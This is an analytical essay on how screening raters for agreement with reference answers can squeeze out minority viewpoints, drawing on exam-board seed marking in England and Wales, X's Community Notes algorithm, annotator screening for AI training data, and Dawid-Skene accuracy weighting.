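Parties to an arbitration see few of an arbitrator's decisions, but an institution that employs many graders can test them all on the same material. It usually keeps the graders whose marks match reference marks set by senior graders or the majority. This is an easy way to catch careless graders, but it also makes agreement with earlier judgments a condition of judging, much as the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) does when it records whether funding decisions followed a reviewer's advice.

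### How a test of agreement changes the pool

Suppose 100 raters take a test of ten yes-or-no items, and passing requires matching the reference answers on at least eight. The 60 raters in group A match them on 90% of items on average, and the 40 in group B on 70%. Each rater in group A then has a 93% chance of passing, and each rater in group B has a 38% chance, so about 56 people from group A and 15 from group B pass. Group B's share falls from 40% of the raters tested to about 22% of those who pass.

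At least two explanations fit these figures. The reference may be right, and B's raters may be making careless mistakes on 30% of items. Or the groups may hold different views on 40% of items, and the people who wrote the reference may have sided with A on three quarters of those. In that case, A would differ from the reference on 10% of all items and B on 30%, even if every rater applied their group's view perfectly.

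If the second explanation is true, it matters who sets the reference for the next test.

| Reference for the second test | A's raters who pass | B's raters who pass | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same setters as before | 52 | 6 | 10% |
| Majority of the raters who passed | 56 | 3 | 4% |

Repeated testing alone shrinks group B. B shrinks faster when the remaining raters set the reference answers, because group A, as the majority, then decides every disputed item. The people already admitted define who is suitable, as in the models of groups that vote in their own members.

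An analyst could check whether B's raters agree with one another. Two raters who each made independent mistakes on 30% of items would agree on 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²), while raters with a common view would agree on nearly all of them. But a common view can be wrong, so the analyst could not tell from agreement alone whether B is mistaken or sees something that A misses.

### Exam boards and pre-marked answers

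In England, exam boards filled about 73,000 examiner contracts in 2025 to mark more than 17 million school exam scripts, according to the exams regulator, Ofqual (2025). Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains how most boards monitor on-screen marking. Senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree a mark for each. The board mixes these "seeds" at random into examiners' ordinary work. If an examiner's mark on a seed is very different from the agreed mark, the board may stop the examiner from marking until it has retrained and checked them. It may also correct their earlier marks.

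Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) reports that seeds, the pre-marked responses used to check examiners, typically make up about 5% of the work. Under the Welsh exam board WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts*, examiners mark eight seeds per question, and the board can permanently exclude an examiner from a question. The principal examiner, who leads the marking of a paper, has final authority on a mark. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* says that the reasons for relying on one person are mainly practical, such as having someone to settle disagreements.

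Boards record every examiner's seed marks, but Ofqual does not publish the results for individual papers because this could compromise the monitoring. For *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues instead recruited up to eight examiners for each of 23 papers from 2016 and 2017 and had each group mark the same 100 scripts. Each principal examiner then rated the others from a sample of their marks, and the researchers excluded anyone with the lowest rating.

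In English, this removed 21 of 79 examiners, and in mathematics none of 21. The gap is consistent with essays leaving more room for disagreement. But in history, only one of 19 examiners was removed, although the remaining examiners' marks varied about as much as in English literature, so the principal examiners' tolerance probably mattered too. Boards use different rules in live marking, so their exclusion rates may differ.

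On one history paper, the other examiners marked higher than the principal examiner by an average of 11% of the available marks. Holmes and colleagues suggest that the team may have misunderstood the standard, or that the principal examiner's standard may have drifted in the eight months since the live marking. The usual rule takes the principal examiner's marks as the reference, so the whole team looks too lenient. If the reference were the majority's marks, the principal examiner would be the outlier.

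Boards choose team leaders partly for the quality of their marking, so agreeing with the principal examiner can also lead to promotion. The team leaders in the study differed from the principal examiner by 6.6% of the available marks, compared with 7.4% for ordinary examiners. If boards promote people for agreeing, the effect on agreement is small.

The choice of seeds also limits how much the system filters out different views. Boards rarely use very difficult answers as seeds, because a seed should have a fairly clear mark. If the invented test had used only items on which A and B agreed, everyone who applied their own group's view would have passed. Such a test can detect careless marking, but it provides little evidence of how an examiner marks disputed answers.

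Ofqual also surveyed more than 18,000 examiners. OCR's *Quality of marking remains stable* summarises the survey and gives the examiners' average age and experience, but not which of them the boards stopped from marking. A board could identify those examiners from its own records and ask a separate senior team to re-mark the scripts they had marked, without seeing the original marks.

### Community Notes

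Volunteers on the social network X write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X publishes the code, and it releases the notes, ratings and contributor data every day, so outsiders can study this system much more closely than they can study exam marking.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, examine a change that X made in February 2022. Before then, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive. The new algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It models each rating, from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful, as

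rating ≈ μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here μ is the general level of ratings, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints by the note's position, both of which the algorithm estimates from past ratings. X shows a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40.

Suppose 90 raters at position +1 call a note helpful and ten at −1 call it unhelpful. Under the old rule, X would have shown it. In the new model, if all the raters are equally lenient, μ + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and μ + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0, so μ + *i*ₙ = 0.5. If μ is 0.17, the note's helpfulness is only 0.33 and it stays hidden. (The real algorithm also penalises large values, which would change these numbers somewhat.)

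A separate rule decides whose ratings count. An older version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives each rater a score of

(*s* − 10*h*) / *t*,

where *t* is the number of ratings the person made before the outcome was known, on notes that later received a verdict, and *s* is how many of these matched the verdict. The penalty *h* counts abusive notes that the person called helpful. Ratings enter the final round of scoring only if the score is at least 0.66. With no penalties, a rater who matched 14 of 20 verdicts counts, and one who matched 13 does not.

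Since September 2022, new contributors to Community Notes have also had to earn the right to write notes by giving others' notes ratings that match the eventual verdicts. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* reports that X later extended this requirement to existing contributors.

From March to September 2022, 12,813 people rated notes, but only 2,171 remained after all the filters. The filters exclude anyone with fewer than ten ratings, among others, and Bertani and colleagues do not say which filter removed whom, so these figures do not show that people were removed for their views.

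The rule on writing rights may have changed what people report as well as who takes part. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Auditing the Auditors* that the share of raters on the less common side of the scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the rule began. The share of these raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. People who joined before the rule moved more towards the majority than newcomers did, so new arrivals probably do not explain the whole change.

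In the researchers' model, a rater reports a weighted average of their own opinion and the verdict they expect. A rater who privately scores a note 0.9 but expects a verdict of 0.1 reports 0.5 if both count equally. That rater stays in the pool, but half of their disagreement is missing from the data used to judge the next rater.

The evidence for this explanation is only moderate. Bertani and colleagues found that raters' positions had been growing less polarised since March 2022, six months before the rule, so some of the later shift may continue that trend. X also relaxed its definition of a helpful note around when it introduced the rule.

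A feedback loop could also form through who keeps participating. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that only about 10% of notes appear on a post, and a writer whose notes stay hidden has less reason to continue.

### People who rate text for AI training

Developers of language models pay people to label or compare pieces of text and train the models on their answers. According to OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the company initially screened applicants for this work by having them flag sensitive text and rank model outputs, and it preferred those who agreed with its researchers. The model therefore learned from people chosen partly because they shared its developers' judgments.

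Most published detail on later screening concerns research datasets, not commercial models. *Who Annotates in NLP* (2026), a survey of how researchers reported their use of raters from 2018 to 2025, classifies attention checks, questions with known answers and the removal of poor raters as forms of quality control. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) finds that consistency with experts was among the most common reasons for selecting raters of arguments. The makers of three datasets excluded people who disagreed with their fellow raters.

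Dataset makers can also test raters on items whose earlier labels all agreed. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) describes a dataset of tweets whose makers used the unanimously labelled ones as hidden test items. The makers discarded any batch of work in which a worker got a test item wrong.

Dataset makers sometimes want to exclude a viewpoint. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting such choices, gives an example in which the makers rejected anyone who did not label certain tweets as toxic. They said openly that they did this to keep members of hateful online communities from being raters.

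There is little evidence on who would fail a test of agreement. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared raters' labels with the combined label on one dataset. Average agreement was 0.42 for political moderates, 0.40 for conservatives and 0.38 for liberals. The differences by politics and by gender were not statistically significant. But many individuals had low agreement, so a strict filter could have removed many raters with little effect on the political or gender balance.

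Clear-cut test items have the same advantage and limit as exam seeds. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), nine people labelled Arabic comments as sexist or not, three for each of three dialects. All nine scored at least 95% on hidden items with an obvious answer, so the researchers excluded nobody. Yet for one dialect, the share of comments each rater called sexist ranged from 33% to 55%.

Publishing habits discourage disagreement among raters. Dataset makers interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) said that reviewers may ask for agreement scores and consider data poor if the scores are low, even when the makers wanted a range of opinions.

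### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

Instead of removing raters who fail a test, an institution can give more weight to those who seem more accurate. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to do this without knowing the right answers. Their method

1. takes the majority answer to each question as a first guess,
2. estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with these guesses,
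3. recalculates the likely answers, giving more weight to raters with fewer estimated errors, and
4. repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing.

When both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand, a rater who is right with probability *p* should get a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). That gives 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time. One 90% rater therefore outweighs five 60% raters who all disagree with them, since the five have a combined weight of 2.03, whereas a simple majority vote would side with the five.

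Choosing raters for their agreement with others works well if the raters do better than chance, judge enough of the same items and make their mistakes independently. A rater who often disagrees with everyone else is then probably wrong, because independent mistakes rarely produce the same pattern of answers.

This reasoning fails when raters share errors. Suppose 60 of 100 raters belong to group A and the rest to group B, the groups disagree on 40% of items, and B is right on all of those. The method's first guess follows the majority, so it estimates that A's raters are always right and B's are right only 60% of the time. It then gives A even more weight and ends up wrong on 40% of items while assigning near certainty to every answer. Hiring more raters from A would raise that confidence without correcting the errors.

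Filters that remove raters have the same weakness. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of X's algorithm in which the filter stopped working once about 12% of raters made the same error, because those raters had shifted the consensus that the filter compared them with.

Alimohammadi and colleagues tested a way of weighting raters that does not penalize them for holding a minority position. Their algorithm first predicts each rating from the rater's leniency, the note's helpfulness and the two positions. It then weights each rater by 1/σ², where σ² is the average squared difference between their ratings and the predictions. A rater whose ratings typically differ from the predictions by 0.2 gets four times the weight of one whose ratings differ by 0.4, even if the first usually disagrees with the majority.

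The algorithm lowered the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28% on data from July 2023 to June 2024. The test shows that the algorithm predicts ratings better, but not that it identifies better notes. A group that is consistently wrong would also keep its weight. Nobody has deployed the algorithm, so it is not known whether raters would report their opinions more honestly under it.

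### Changing the reference

X's switch from majority rule to agreement across viewpoints is the largest test of a different reference for assessing raters. After the switch, raters' estimated positions became less polarised, including those of people who had taken part before it. A measure of how neatly contributors divided into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, although the share of negative relationships rose from 32% to 39%. There was no comparison group, so other changes on the platform may have contributed.

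It is less clear that the notes improved. Bertani and colleagues asked outside evaluators to rate 80 notes from before the switch and 80 from after. The later notes scored higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also drew these notes at random from all the notes people had written, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the algorithm chose better notes to display.

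Requiring broad agreement also leaves some cases undecided. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that a note can receive dozens of ratings and still stay hidden because the early ones split sharply by viewpoint. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports a rerun of the algorithm on notes that X had displayed and later withdrawn. Leaving out raters whose views differed from those of the notes' usual supporters raised the notes' scores substantially, so whether a note stayed up depended on whose ratings counted.

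Exam boards could have two examiners mark each script, though this would double the amount of marking. According to Ofqual's *Review of double marking research* (2014), combining independent marks allows for the fact that examiners can legitimately differ and that a student may not have one true score. If groups A and B each marked every script once, both views would affect the result and neither group would fail for disagreeing with the other.

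For datasets, *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends publishing each rater's labels alongside the combined labels and testing models against both. Later researchers could then recover a view that the majority had outvoted, unless the raters who held it had already been removed.

An institution can check some answers against outside facts, such as whether a computer program runs or a quotation is genuine. Suppose such a check showed that A and B were each right on half of the items they disputed. Both groups would match the corrected reference on 80% of items and have a 68% chance of passing, so B would keep its 40% share. If B were simply careless, the check would show that too. No such check exists for the quality of an essay, but a board could randomly select some examiners who narrowly fail the seeds, let them continue, and have a second examiner mark all their scripts.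 It could then see whether the examiners it normally stops mark worse.
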